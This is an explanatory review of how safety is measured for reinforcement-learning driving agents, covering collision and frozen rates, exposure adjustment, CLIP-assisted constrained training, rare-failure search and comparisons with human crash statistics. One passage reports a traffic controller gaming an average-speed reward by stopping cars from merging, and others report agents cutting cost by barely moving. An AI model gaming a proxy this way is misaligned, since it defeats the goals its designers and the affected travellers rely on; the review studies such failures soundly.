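The method calculates whether the car could avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible. For example, suppose the car travels at 10 m/s behind a vehicle at 6 m/s, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the reaction time is an eighth of a second. The car covers 1.25 m before it brakes and 8.3 m while braking, and the vehicle ahead covers 3 m before it stops, so the safe gap is about 6.6 m. The policy may speed up, slow down, carry on or change lanes only if the action passes a safety table based on these gaps. If its first choice fails, other networks, trained on smaller sets of actions, propose alternatives.

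A neighbouring vehicle that swerves into the lane three metres ahead breaks the rule before the car can respond. When vehicles on all sides are too close, the safety table allows the car to keep its speed, so an agent can obey the table at every step and still crash. Counting the agent's rule violations would miss these crashes, which is a reason to count collisions.

In the harder test, each car in a neighbouring lane could make one forced lane change per episode when the ego vehicle came close enough. The probability was 1/9 for an aggressive driver, 1/27 for a cautious one and zero for a normal one. The three types were equally common, so the average was about 5%. If the ego vehicle passed five neighbouring cars per episode, which is a guess, about 22% of episodes would include a forced lane change. A collision rate of 13.4% would then mean that around 60% of those episodes ended in a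 crash. The example shows that the collision rate depends as much on how often the test forces a lane change as on how well the agent responds.

The two-lane results show why the ordinary test was too easy. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision for the new method and five other methods.

| Method | Ordinary traffic | Forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0% | 7.1% |
| Action checking adapted to more road types | 0% | 12.5% |
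| Basic action checking | 0% | 62.0% |
| Training with a cost limit | 3.1% | 62.1% |
| Rule-based driver takes over in danger | 10.9% | 21.9% |
| No safety mechanism | 91.4% | 95.0% |

Three methods have no collisions in ordinary traffic, but one of them crashes in 62% of episodes when other cars cut in. The rule-based takeover has a higher collision rate than training with a cost limit in ordinary traffic, but a much lower one when cars cut in. A developer who tested only in ordinary traffic would have had no reason to prefer the new method over basic action checking, and might have wrongly chosen training with a cost limit over the rule-based takeover.

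Collision counts include crashes regardless of fault, and most people would blame these on the car that swerved. They still matter, because a good driver avoids many crashes that would have been somebody else's fault. But a 13.4% collision rate caused by other drivers' swerves needs a different remedy from the same rate caused by the agent's own lane changes.

For multi-lane and ramp driving, each method had ten runs of 100 episodes. By the rule of three, no collisions in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.3%. The agent's task was also made easier because it read the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator instead of using sensors, and because its top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is very slow for a highway.

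Yan and colleagues' conclusion that their method avoids collisions in both training and deployment holds only for ordinary traffic. For forced lane changes, they report practically no collisions in training but a 7.1% collision rate in two-lane deployment. This pattern is odd because agents usually take more risks while they explore.

### Episodes cut short and distance covered

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, an expert watched the agent drive with continuous control and took over when it made mistakes. The agent learned from these corrections. But people often react late, and an expert who takes over just before the car hits a tree teaches the agent to avoid trees but not to stay on the road.

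The new method accounts for the delay. After each intervention, the expert rates how serious the situation had become, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that nobody could prevent. Suppose the expert intervened at level 3 in one stretch of driving, and in another would have intervened at level 2 but never needed to. The first stretch must contain more accumulated error than the second. A network trained on many such comparisons estimates how bad each action is, and the policy learns to imitate the expert while avoiding actions with a high estimate.

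Zhu and colleagues reported the *termination rate* (the share of episodes that ended early in a failure) and the average distance covered. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Method | Termination rate | Distance (simulator units) | Terminations per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 34% | 928 | 0.37 |
| Comparing pairs of drives | 83% | 513 | 1.6 |
| Imitation only | 85% | 510 | 1.7 |
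| Penalty for straying from the expert's actions | 84% | 381 | 2.2 |
| Penalty for actions shortly before an intervention | 100% | 130 | 7.7 |

The last two methods have fairly similar termination rates, at 84% and 100%, but the last one fails three and a half times as often per unit of distance. An episode can fail only once, so a rate per episode barely distinguishes between methods when nearly every episode fails. The distance column shows how soon the failures came.

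Measuring by distance also widens the new method's lead over imitation alone, from 2.5 times to about 4.6 times. The new method drove 5% slower on average (2.23 units against 2.34), which may explain part of the lead, but the difference is too small to explain much of it. A larger qualification is that the agent received more than 2,200 interventions, the most of any experiment in the study. When the researchers replaced the expert's ratings with rougher ones, the termination rate rose from 34% to 58%, still lower than any rival method's.

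Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay itself with a simulated humanoid robot, not on the highway. Imitation from late corrections led to about three times as many terminations as imitation from prompt ones. The highway results show that the new method handles the delays that occurred better, but they don't show how much harm the delays did.

This agent may not be worse than the unprotected ones in Tomashevskiy's tests, even though its termination rate was 34% and they crashed at rates of around 10%. This agent drove in denser and faster traffic, had to steer for itself, and could also fail by leaving the road.

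### Cars that neither crash nor arrive

An overcautious car may stop on the entry ramp, where it won't hit anyone but also won't merge. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*. A *frozen rate* measures the share of episodes in which the car neither fails nor finishes. These episodes are much like the timeouts in the lava mazes.

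The frozen rate, the share of episodes in which the car neither failed nor finished, can help explain a fall in crashes. At the intersection, the method of Zhu and colleagues had a termination rate of 39.9%, against 44.9% for imitation only, but it also completed the turn slightly less often, in 51.3% of episodes against 52.0%. The frozen rate rose from 3.1% to 8.8%, so the episodes that no longer ended in a crash mostly ended with the car still waiting. At the roundabout, by contrast, terminations fell by 12.6 points and completions rose by 11.

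The frozen rate counts stopping against a driver even when stopping is correct, such as when two other cars have crashed and blocked the intersection. A fairer version would leave out episodes that no driver could have finished.

A car can also drive smoothly but fail its task. In the highway exit task tested by Yan and colleagues, the rule-based takeover method had a collision rate of 2.2% but took the exit in only 0.1% of episodes. The new method had no collisions and took the exit in 80.2%. Episodes counted as successes in these tests can include collisions. On the entry ramp, the takeover method merged successfully in 89.3% of episodes, although only 48.2% were free of collisions, so its frozen rate can't be calculated from those two figures.

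Li and colleagues give their agent a cost for a predicted collision, for reaching the end of the ramp without merging, and for trying to enter an occupied lane. The permitted cost depends on the traffic and on how much risk the user prefers. A collision rate for this agent therefore describes one setting of the system, and a user who asks for bolder driving should expect a higher rate.

### Smaller gaps and fewer crashes

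*Minimum distance* is the closest the car comes to another vehicle during an episode. In Tomashevskiy's tests on *merge-v0*, it mostly fell as collisions fell, although one would expect it to rise. The table compares versions of the forecasting layer when traffic conditions had a 30% chance of changing after each episode.

| Safety layer | Collision rate | Minimum distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
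| None | 17.52% | 19.4 | 10.5 |
| Fixed safety limit | 6.72% | 27.5 | 9.9 |
| Limit adapted to current conditions | 2.74% | 16.3 | 10.9 |
| Forecast conditions, without calibration | 2.03% | 15.8 | 10.5 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 13.8 | 11.7 |

With the fixed limit, the car stayed farthest from other vehicles but had 32 times as many collisions as with the full method. The fixed limit still accounted for more than half of the total reduction in collisions, so much of the benefit comes from having any safety layer.

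Crashes further complicate the comparison of distances. If a crash counts as a distance of zero, the unprotected agent's minimum distance must have averaged about 23.5 in the episodes without a crash. The overall average of 19.4 is not typical of those episodes or of the one in six with a crash.

Tomashevskiy sees the smaller gaps as a trade-off between distance and mobility. The paper on the budget shield found the same pattern but presents it as an advantage, because the car can use narrow gaps in dense traffic and the shield intervenes only when an action is too risky. The low collision rates fit that reading, but smaller gaps also leave less room to handle conditions the simulator doesn't include, such as a late sensor reading or a wet road. Measuring the collision rate with delayed braking, or with neighbouring cars that swerve as they did in CARLA, could show which matters more.

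The averages also give little information about the worst episodes. The risk of these outcomes is called *tail risk* and is usually measured by *conditional value at risk*, the average outcome in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%. This measure adds nothing when the data records only whether each episode ended in a crash. If 0.34% of episodes end in a crash, then 34% of the worst 1% do, and any agent with fewer crashes scores better on both measures.

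The average impact speed in the worst 1% of episodes is useful when crashes differ in severity. Suppose two agents each crash in ten of 1,000 episodes, one at an impact speed of 2 m/s and the other at 20 m/s. Both have a collision rate of 1%, but the second agent's average impact speed in the worst 1% of episodes is ten times as high, and its impact energy is 100 times as high. The average speed is less precise, however, because it is based on only ten episodes.

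The forecasting layer uses a related idea to predict a pessimistic clearance. Its standard form predicts a *quantile*, such as the clearance the car will exceed 95% of the time. The quantile shows where the worst 5% of cases begin but not how bad they get. Two manoeuvres could have the same quantile even if, in those cases, one goes slightly wrong and the other ends in a crash. Tomashevskiy suggests conditional value at risk as a more cautious alternative, but used the quantile in the experiments.

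### Roads with several learning vehicles

In all these studies, one car learns to drive among cars that follow fixed rules. If several cars learn, each is part of the others' traffic, as in the gridworlds with several agents. Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which several automated cars learn together to merge among human-driven ones. There, a supervisor checks the cars with the highest priority first, because checking every combination of moves would take too long.

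One possible collision rate for such roads is the number of vehicles that collide divided by the number that *depart* (enter the simulated road). Like the rate per agent in a gridworld, it doesn't show how many vehicles were in each crash. If 200 vehicles depart, one ten-vehicle pile-up and five two-vehicle crashes both give a rate of 5%.

The divisor can also distort the collision rate. If it counts every vehicle that has departed, it includes those still on the road when the test stops, which have had less time to crash. In a short test with many late departures, the rate will therefore look too low. Traffic jams can have a similar effect. If the learned cars drive so slowly that most vehicles are still far from the busy junction when the test ends, the collision rate may fall even though the cars are no better at using the junction.

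The collision rate also depends on which vehicles are counted. Suppose a road has 20 learned cars and 180 cars that follow fixed rules, and four learned cars crash, each into a different rule-following car. The collision rate is 4% for all vehicles, 20% for the learned cars and 2.2% for the rule-following cars. If the share of learned cars rises during an experiment, the overall rate can rise even when their driving stays the same.

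Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, show that average speed can be a poor measure of good traffic. In one experiment, a learned controller influenced traffic at a highway merge. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Controllers with small neural networks let cars merge. Those with larger networks kept the average speed high by stopping cars from merging, since merging slows down the more numerous cars already on the highway.

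A controller rewarded for average speed can get a higher reward by leaving a car on the ramp, even though that car never completes its trip. Suppose 20 cars travel at 25 m/s while one waits on the ramp, which makes the average speed 23.8 m/s. If the waiting car joins and everyone slows to 20 m/s, the average drops to 20 m/s.

The controller in that experiment exploited a safety proxy based on speed rather than collision rate, and the resulting harm was delay. Counting collisions would not have revealed the problem, because a car that never leaves the ramp has very little chance of hitting anything.

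## Crash costs and distance driven in MetaDrive and FormulaOne

A safety method can lower the catastrophe rate simply by making cars less active. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming tested their own method in two driving simulators and found signs of this in both. Their main result was fewer catastrophes at the hardest level of one simulator, but a second round of training weakened it. In the other simulator, the method looked safer than one version of the baseline and less safe than the other.

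### A catastrophe defined by its cost

Tetteh and Fleming set a cost budget of 25 per episode. An episode is a violation if its cost exceeds 25, and a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, which is four times the budget.

In FormulaOne, a simulated race track, each step in contact with a barrier or wall costs 1. A step lasts 0.04 seconds, so just over four seconds of contact in a 40-second episode counts as a catastrophe. A car that hits a barrier at full speed and bounces off may incur a cost of only 1 or 2, while one that leans gently against a barrier for five seconds causes a catastrophe. Whether an episode counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on how long contact lasts, not on how hard the car hits. It also depends on the budget, so an episode with a cost of 150 would no longer be a catastrophe if the budget were 50.

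In MetaDrive, the exact threshold matters little. At the hardest level, 39.2% of the baseline's episodes were violations (cost above 25) and 31.6% were catastrophes (cost above 100), so only 7.6% fell between the two thresholds. The average cost over all episodes was 149.8, so the catastrophes must have averaged at least 400. Most episodes had either a low cost or a very high one, probably because a crash doesn't end the episode and a car that gets stuck keeps incurring cost.

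### Results at three levels of traffic

The baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, which increases the penalty on cost while the agent exceeds its cost limit. The new method adds CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The method gives the agent a small bonus when images from the simulator match descriptions such as "the car is making safe forward progress along the road". A second CLIP score, for descriptions of danger, was meant to increase the penalty on cost but had almost no effect.

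The CLIP scores were meant to reveal an approaching crash from an image before the simulator assigned a cost for it. In FormulaOne, none of the scores rose in the 40 steps before a contact, so they gave no early warning. Tetteh and Fleming did not run this check in MetaDrive.

MetaDrive assembles roads from blocks, and its harder levels have longer roads and denser traffic. Each trained policy drove 50 test episodes on layouts from the same pool as the training layouts, so the test does not measure performance on unfamiliar roads.

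| Level | Road blocks | Traffic density | Training runs per method | Catastrophes, baseline | Catastrophes, CLIP method | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| Medium | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| Hard | 7 | 0.35 | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |

The intervals come from resampling the training runs 10,000 times, so they reflect differences between runs as well as the number of episodes. On Hard, the CLIP method had fewer catastrophes for nine of the ten seeds. On Easy, it had more catastrophes for all three seeds, but three runs per method are too few for an exact test to give a conventionally significant result. Tetteh and Fleming have not found the cause of the increase on Easy.

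The length of the road changes along with the traffic, so the experiment can't show whether the amount of traffic is what makes the method help in dense traffic and do harm in light traffic. In a further test, where a car had to reach a goal among puddles and a moving box, the catastrophe rates were 13.2% for the baseline and 12.7% for the CLIP method, with no detectable difference between them.

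### A second round of training

Tetteh and Fleming trained the CLIP method twice in MetaDrive. They meant the second set of runs to test a different setting, but the setting never took effect, so the second set repeats the first with five runs per level. From the first set to the second, the catastrophe rate rose from 19.4% to 27.6% on Hard, but fell from 28.0% to 21.2% on Medium and from 32.7% to 25.2% on Easy. The two sets therefore differed by about 7 to 8 points on each level, while the improvement on Hard was 12.2 points.

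Four seeds appear in both rounds of training on Hard. Over those four, the CLIP method's catastrophe rate works out at 23.0% in the first round and 34.5% in the second, while the baseline's was 30.5%. With only those seeds, the method would have looked better than the baseline in the first round and worse in the second.

Pooling both sets gives a rate of 22.1% over 15 runs, which is 9.5 points below the baseline. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from a 21-point reduction to a 2-point increase. An improvement is still the most likely interpretation, but the data are now also consistent with no effect.

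Results with two other sets of descriptions also favour the method, with catastrophe rates on Hard of 22.2% and 20.4% over ten runs each. But all these comparisons use the same ten baseline runs, so an unlucky baseline would make every version of the method look good. One baseline run had a catastrophe rate of 60%, and without it the original reduction shrinks from 12.2 percentage points to 8.9. Ten more baseline runs would probably be more informative than ten more runs of the CLIP method.

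The test design may also affect the results. In an earlier test, with random traffic and one simulator reused for all episodes, the CLIP method cut catastrophes from 41.0% to 26.0% on Medium but only from 28.3% to 26.7% on Hard. The pattern was nearly reversed in the final test, which showed no gain on Medium. The policies also differed, so the test design is not the only possible explanation. The final test is the better one because reusing a simulator lets one episode affect the next.

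### Cars that barely drove

On Hard, 143 of the CLIP method's 500 episodes (28.6%) were inactive, meaning they had no cost and a total reward below 20, compared with 26 of the baseline's 500 (5.2%). The CLIP method had 97 catastrophes, 61 fewer than the baseline's 158, but it had 117 more inactive episodes.

If we leave out the inactive episodes, the catastrophe rate still falls from 33.3% to 27.2%, about half the original reduction. This adjustment is crude because nobody knows how those drives would have gone if the cars had set off. Two training runs account for many of the inactive episodes, but not all 143, since two runs have only 100 test episodes between them.

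Average reward per episode rose from −653 to −468, but this doesn't help to tell caution from idleness, because reward in this simulator is almost a second measure of cost. Across the 36 training runs, average reward and average cost had a correlation of −0.995, and when the two methods are compared at each level, every extra unit of cost went with roughly four to five points less reward. A car that stood still all episode, and that nobody hit, would score about zero, far better than the average for either method. Distance driven or the share of routes completed would distinguish caution from idleness, but Tetteh and Fleming measured progress only in FormulaOne.

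The bonus itself may have encouraged the car to stay still. In one Hard run, CLIP's score averaged 0.618 out of 1, which could add up to about 62 points over 1,000 steps. The method was supposed to withhold the bonus when CLIP's output was unclear, but in sampled Hard videos it typically gave 90% or more of it. A car parked on a clear road could presumably collect most of that bonus without risking a crash.

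### Cost and distance on a race track

The FormulaOne track has walls, 200 barriers at the hardest level, and seven goals that the car must reach in order. Tetteh and Fleming tested 20 trained policies for 50 episodes each, and no car reached the first goal in any of the 1,000 episodes.

Since every policy failed the task completely, low cost could mean careful driving or very little driving. The table shows averages for six methods, excluding one of the 20 runs because it had saved only its untrained starting network.

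| Method | Distance (simulator units) | Cost per episode | Cost per unit of distance | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit (PPO) | 5.69 | 342.0 | 60 | 68.0% |
| Baseline with a cost limit | 3.47 | 85.8 | 25 | 19.3% |
| Full CLIP method | 2.31 | 15.7 | 7 | 4.4% |
| Another cost-limited algorithm (CPO) | 2.23 | 38.9 | 17 | 10.0% |
| CLIP method that always pays the full bonus | 2.14 | 22.6 | 11 | 7.3% |
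| The same, with no CLIP effect on the price of cost | 1.91 | 21.6 | 11 | 6.0% |

Across the six methods, average cost correlated with distance at 0.978. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost here largely reflects less movement, but add that much of the correlation comes from the first two methods in the table. Among the other four, distance hardly varies while cost varies by a factor of 2.5, and the correlation is only about 0.09. Across 950 episodes the correlation was 0.382, so distance accounts for about 15% of the variation in cost between episodes.

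A correlation close to 1 also doesn't mean that cost is proportional to distance. PPO drove 2.5 times as far as the full CLIP method but had 22 times the cost, so its cost per unit of distance was roughly nine times as high. Dividing by distance hardly changes the order of the six methods. PPO may drive worse, and it may also reach harder parts of the track, since there are far more barriers near the goals than elsewhere and PPO got closest to the first goal. A car pinned against a barrier adds cost at every step without covering any distance, so cost per unit of distance partly measures how often cars get stuck.

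The discarded run also suggests that most of the constrained agents learned to move less than an untrained network. The untrained network in that run drove 3.8 units per episode, at a cost of 308, which was further than the average for any of the five trained methods with a cost limit. This is only one run, but it fits Tetteh and Fleming's description of low cost with almost no reward as "degenerate".

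This would not have been visible in the training records. Over its last training epochs, the full CLIP method averaged a reward of 31.8 per episode, nearly all of it from the CLIP bonus. The same policies received a reward of 0.06 on the plain track without the bonus.

### One method and two baselines

In FormulaOne, too, the choice of baseline can reverse a result. Tetteh and Fleming trained two PPO-Lagrangian baselines. The matched baseline used the same optimisation settings as the CLIP method. The unmatched one made 10 passes over each batch of experience instead of 40, started with a slightly different weight on cost, and used other seeds. The rates below come from the first 20 test episodes of each run, and the average costs from all 50.

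| Method | Training runs | Violations | Catastrophes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | 2 | 17.5% | 2.5% | 10.7 |
| Full CLIP method | 5 | 18.0% | 8.0% | 22.1 |
| Unmatched baseline | 3 | 26.7% | 18.3% | 108.6 |

The CLIP method's catastrophe rate is 10.3 points lower than the unmatched baseline's but 5.5 points higher than the matched baseline's. A significance test doesn't protect against the error of using an unmatched baseline. The test for lower average cost gives p = 0.018 with the unmatched baseline, which would normally count as a clear success, and p = 0.90 with the matched one.

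The matched baseline is the fairer comparison, but its 2.5% catastrophe rate comes from a single catastrophe in 40 episodes. The result also depends on the threshold, since the CLIP method and the matched baseline have almost equal violation rates. Tetteh and Fleming think the whole comparison says little about safety, which seems right because none of these cars drove any meaningful distance.

### Penalties that stop a car from trying

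In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained simulated cars to merge onto a highway and to turn left across oncoming traffic. A car lost 50 points for a collision, earned 10 to 60 for completing the manoeuvre, depending on how quickly it finished, and earned nothing if it failed to complete it. They first tried to make the cars safer by raising the collision penalty, for example to 1,000, but the cars became so cautious that they often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

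Suppose a successful merge earns 30 points. With a crash penalty of 50, attempting the merge scores better on average than waiting as long as the chance of a crash is below 30/80, or 37.5%. With a penalty of 1,000, that threshold falls to 30/1,030, or about 3%. A car that is still learning to merge will crash more often than that, so it learns to wait and never gets the practice that would make merging safe.

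The paper's method trains the car on the average of its worst outcomes, the conditional value at risk used in the highway studies. An adjustable parameter sets the share of outcomes that counts, and a smaller share makes the car more cautious. The paper tests merging in six kinds of traffic that were faster or denser than in training, with 100 trials in each. The table totals the results of the six tests and includes DDPG, a standard algorithm that maximises average reward.

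| Trained on | Collisions in 600 trials | Successful merges | Collisions per 100 successful merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 2% of outcomes | 1 | 24 | 4.2 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 44 | 2.3 |
| Worst 30% | 2 | 297 | 0.7 |
| Worst 60% | 9 | 501 | 1.8 |
| All outcomes | 73 | 505 | 14.5 |
| DDPG | 22 | 578 | 3.8 |

The most cautious car had a collision rate as low as any other car's, but it merged in only 4% of trials. It had no fewer collisions per successful merge than DDPG, though its figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single collision. The car trained on the worst 30% crashed almost as rarely as the most cautious car and merged twelve times as often.

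Caution did not always have this effect. Even the most cautious cars merged every time without a collision in the traffic they had trained in, and they also completed every left turn in unfamiliar traffic. Tang and colleagues write that their cautious policies kept a high success rate in unfamiliar traffic, which is true of the left turns but not of the merges.

Safety instructions can also make a machine less active without making it much safer. Huang and colleagues added such instructions to the prompt of a simulated robot arm. A short warning reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 71.8% to 69.4%, and the success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%. A long list of safety rules reduced violations to 65.1% and success to 6.9%. They tried only two prompts on one robot model and call the result exploratory.

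### When dividing by exposure changes the ranking

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues ranked robot policies by the share of episodes with a violation and then by violations per opportunity to break a safety rule. The two rankings were identical on both of their task suites, although the cases above suggest that safety rankings should change once researchers adjust for how much each agent did.

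The weaker robots in that study fumbled, tried again and bumped into things, so they had more opportunities for a violation per episode than the capable ones. Across policies, opportunities per episode and success had a correlation of −0.97. Dividing violations by opportunities therefore made the weaker robots look better, whereas dividing by successful merges in the merging test made the least active car look worse.

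Dividing violations by opportunities did change the result when Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training a single robot model. The success rate rose from 17.8% with the weakest training to 54.7% with the strongest, and violations fell by 26%. But opportunities to break a rule also fell by 26%, and violations per opportunity stayed at about 5% for all three. The better-trained robot broke fewer rules because its actions created fewer opportunities to break them.

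A ranking reverses only if the policy that looks safer has less exposure by a larger factor than it has less harm. This explains the earlier example of two drivers, one of whom had half as many crashes over a fifth of the distance. The same check works for the driving experiments:

| Comparison | Harm is lower by a factor of | Exposure is lower by a factor of | Ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
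| Most cautious car against DDPG, merging | 22 (collisions) | 24 (successful merges) | Yes, barely |
| Full CLIP method against PPO, FormulaOne | 22 (cost) | 2.5 (distance) | No |
| CLIP method against baseline, MetaDrive Hard | 1.6 (catastrophes) | 1.3 (episodes that were not inactive) | No |

The MetaDrive comparison is the least certain, because an episode counts as active even if the car drove only a short distance. If the CLIP method's cars drove less than about 60% as far as the baseline's, they had more catastrophes per kilometre.

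Adjusting for exposure should therefore matter most when a method can reduce its exposure with little loss of reward, for example when the penalty for harm is large and there is none for waiting, and when the difference in harm is small. It matters less when the agents do similar amounts of work. Huang and colleagues propose a direct check called *coverage*, which counts how many of the safety rules that take effect when a person does the task also take effect when the robot does it. A robot that stalls at the start has few violations but low coverage.

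Adjusting too much can hide real improvements in safety, though. A driver who overtakes half as often, at the same risk each time, has half as many overtaking crashes. Dividing crashes by the number of overtakes would erase that improvement, even though choosing to overtake less is part of driving safely. Dividing by completed journeys would keep it, without giving credit to a car that never sets off.

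## From simulated crashes to real road safety

With its safety layer, the agent in Tomashevskiy's study had a collision rate of 0.34% per episode on *highway-v0*. Official road statistics count crashes per mile or kilometre, so a comparison needs a distance for each episode. An episode lasts up to 40 seconds. If we assume an average speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car covers 1 km, and

$$\frac{1 \text{ km}}{0.0034} \approx 294 \text{ km per collision.}$$

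That is about 5,500 collisions per million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo quotes US totals for 2022 of 5.93 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. This is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The simulator counts how often one particular car is in a collision, so the second figure is the right one to compare. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles.

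On these figures, the simulated car crashes about 1,700 times as often as the average American vehicle. The assumed speed matters little, since 20 m/s would give one collision per 235 km and 30 m/s one per 353 km. The definition of a crash matters more, because the simulator counts any contact, while about half of all road crashes are never reported to police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study. If the human rate is doubled to include unreported crashes, the simulated car still crashes about 800 times as often.

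The human rate is easy to get wrong by a similar factor. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, then an "accident rate" of 1.34 per 100 million miles. The second number must be a rate of deaths or fatal crashes, since the paper puts the fatal crash rate at 1.1 to 1.4. Using it as the rate of all crashes would make human drivers look more than 150 times safer than they are.

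The factor of 1,700 compares the agent's collision rate in simulated traffic with the human rate on American roads, where the average mile is easier, so it doesn't measure how much worse the agent drives than a person. That would require a human driver's collision rate in the same simulated traffic. A claim about road safety would also take much more testing. To match the human rate, the agent could collide in only one 1 km episode out of about 490,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million episodes without a collision.

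### Finding failures that random tests miss

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues looked for a more efficient way to find rare failures. They trained five agents to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with no other cars on the track. Twelve numbers set the shape of the track in each episode, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. On randomly chosen tracks, the median agent failed about once in 1,000 episodes. An agent with that failure rate has a 61% chance of completing a 500-episode test without a failure.

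The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict, from the shape of a track, how likely the agent was to crash on it. A good agent provides very few crashes to learn from, so they used records from the agent's own training, when it crashed more often, which required no extra driving. They also gave the network a measure of how far training had progressed at each crash.

To search for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent crashes. For the median agent, this took five episodes and about six minutes, including the time to train the predictor, compared with 1,000 episodes and 2.7 hours for random testing.

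The gain was larger for a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, but the predictor found a fall in 33 episodes. Random testing for about 300,000 episodes, as many as the agent had trained for, would still have had a 7% chance of finding no falls.

Rare failures also make it hard to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even after 500,000 episodes, so it gave no reason to prefer one of the 36 to another. With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues could pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would give on average. Taking the last version would not have worked well, because reliability went up and down during training.

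A simpler search replays the situations in which the agent failed during training. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell in others. The predictor can generalise to new situations, but it assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. That isn't always true, since the *Road Runner* agent discovered a new way to die after 16 million frames.

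### Recovering a crash rate from dangerous tests

A search of this kind does what Christiano proposed, since it looks for catastrophes instead of waiting for them. On its own it can't tell us how often they happen, because the tester has deliberately chosen dangerous tracks. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives each crash a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t.$$

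Here $c_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p(x_t)$ is how often the situation $x_t$ occurs in ordinary driving, and $q(x_t)$ is how often it occurs in the test. A situation that occurs 50 times as often in the test as in ordinary driving gets a weight of 1/50.

For example, suppose 1% of tracks are hard and the rest are easy, and a tester runs 500 episodes on each kind.

| | Easy tracks | Hard tracks |
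|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary episodes | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of a crash | 0.01% | 10% |
| Share of test episodes | 50% | 50% |
| Expected crashes in the test | 0.05 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Expected weighted crashes | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The raw crash rate in this test is 5%. The weighted total is 1.1 crashes in 1,000 episodes, or 0.11%, which is the true rate in ordinary driving. A random test of the same length would also produce 1.1 crashes on average, but a third of such tests would produce none.

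The weighted estimate is right on average, though a single test can be far off. In about 95% of such tests, no easy track produces a crash, and the estimate is close to 0.10%. In most of the others, one easy track produces a crash with a weight of 1.98, which raises the estimate to about 0.30%. If the predictor wrongly treats a dangerous kind of track as safe, the errors get larger, with most tests underestimating the risk and a few overestimating it badly. If the tester never runs some kind of track on which the agent can crash, no weighting can correct the result.

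Testing only on the most dangerous tracks is therefore not the best approach. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least if the tester samples each situation in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the *square root* of its crash probability. In the example, the tester would run only about 24% of the episodes on hard tracks.

In the racing simulator, random testing needed 11,000 episodes to estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while the weighted method needed 750. For the humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 episodes and the weighted method 15,000. These reductions, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate of the rate has to account for every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate the risk if the predictor misses some failures.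 They suggest running a random test alongside it and relying on that test if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the number of episodes.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* reduces the amount of testing much further. It runs a driving system through 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, just under half an hour in total. It gives each case an importance weight and converts the passes and failures into an accident rate per distance, which can be compared with that of human drivers. A conclusion about hundreds of thousands of kilometres therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of cases and their weights, and a mistake in either would not show up in the pass rate.

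Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often each situation occurs in ordinary driving. This is easy in the racing simulator, because the designers chose the distribution of tracks, but on roads someone has to measure it. Yan and colleagues found a 7.1% collision rate with forced lane changes on two lanes. Converting that to a rate per kilometre on a real highway would require data on how often real drivers cut in that closely. Importance sampling removes the bias from choosing dangerous tests, but the result is still a crash rate for simulated traffic.

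### 275 million miles without a death

The alternative is to drive on real roads and count. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. The reasoning is that of the rule of three, with miles in place of episodes. To show with confidence $C$ that the probability of driving a mile without a failure is at least $R$, the fleet has to drive $n$ failure-free miles, where $R^n = 1 - C$, so

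$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $R = 1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8}$. With $C = 0.95$,

$$n \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance, assuming nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would require 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

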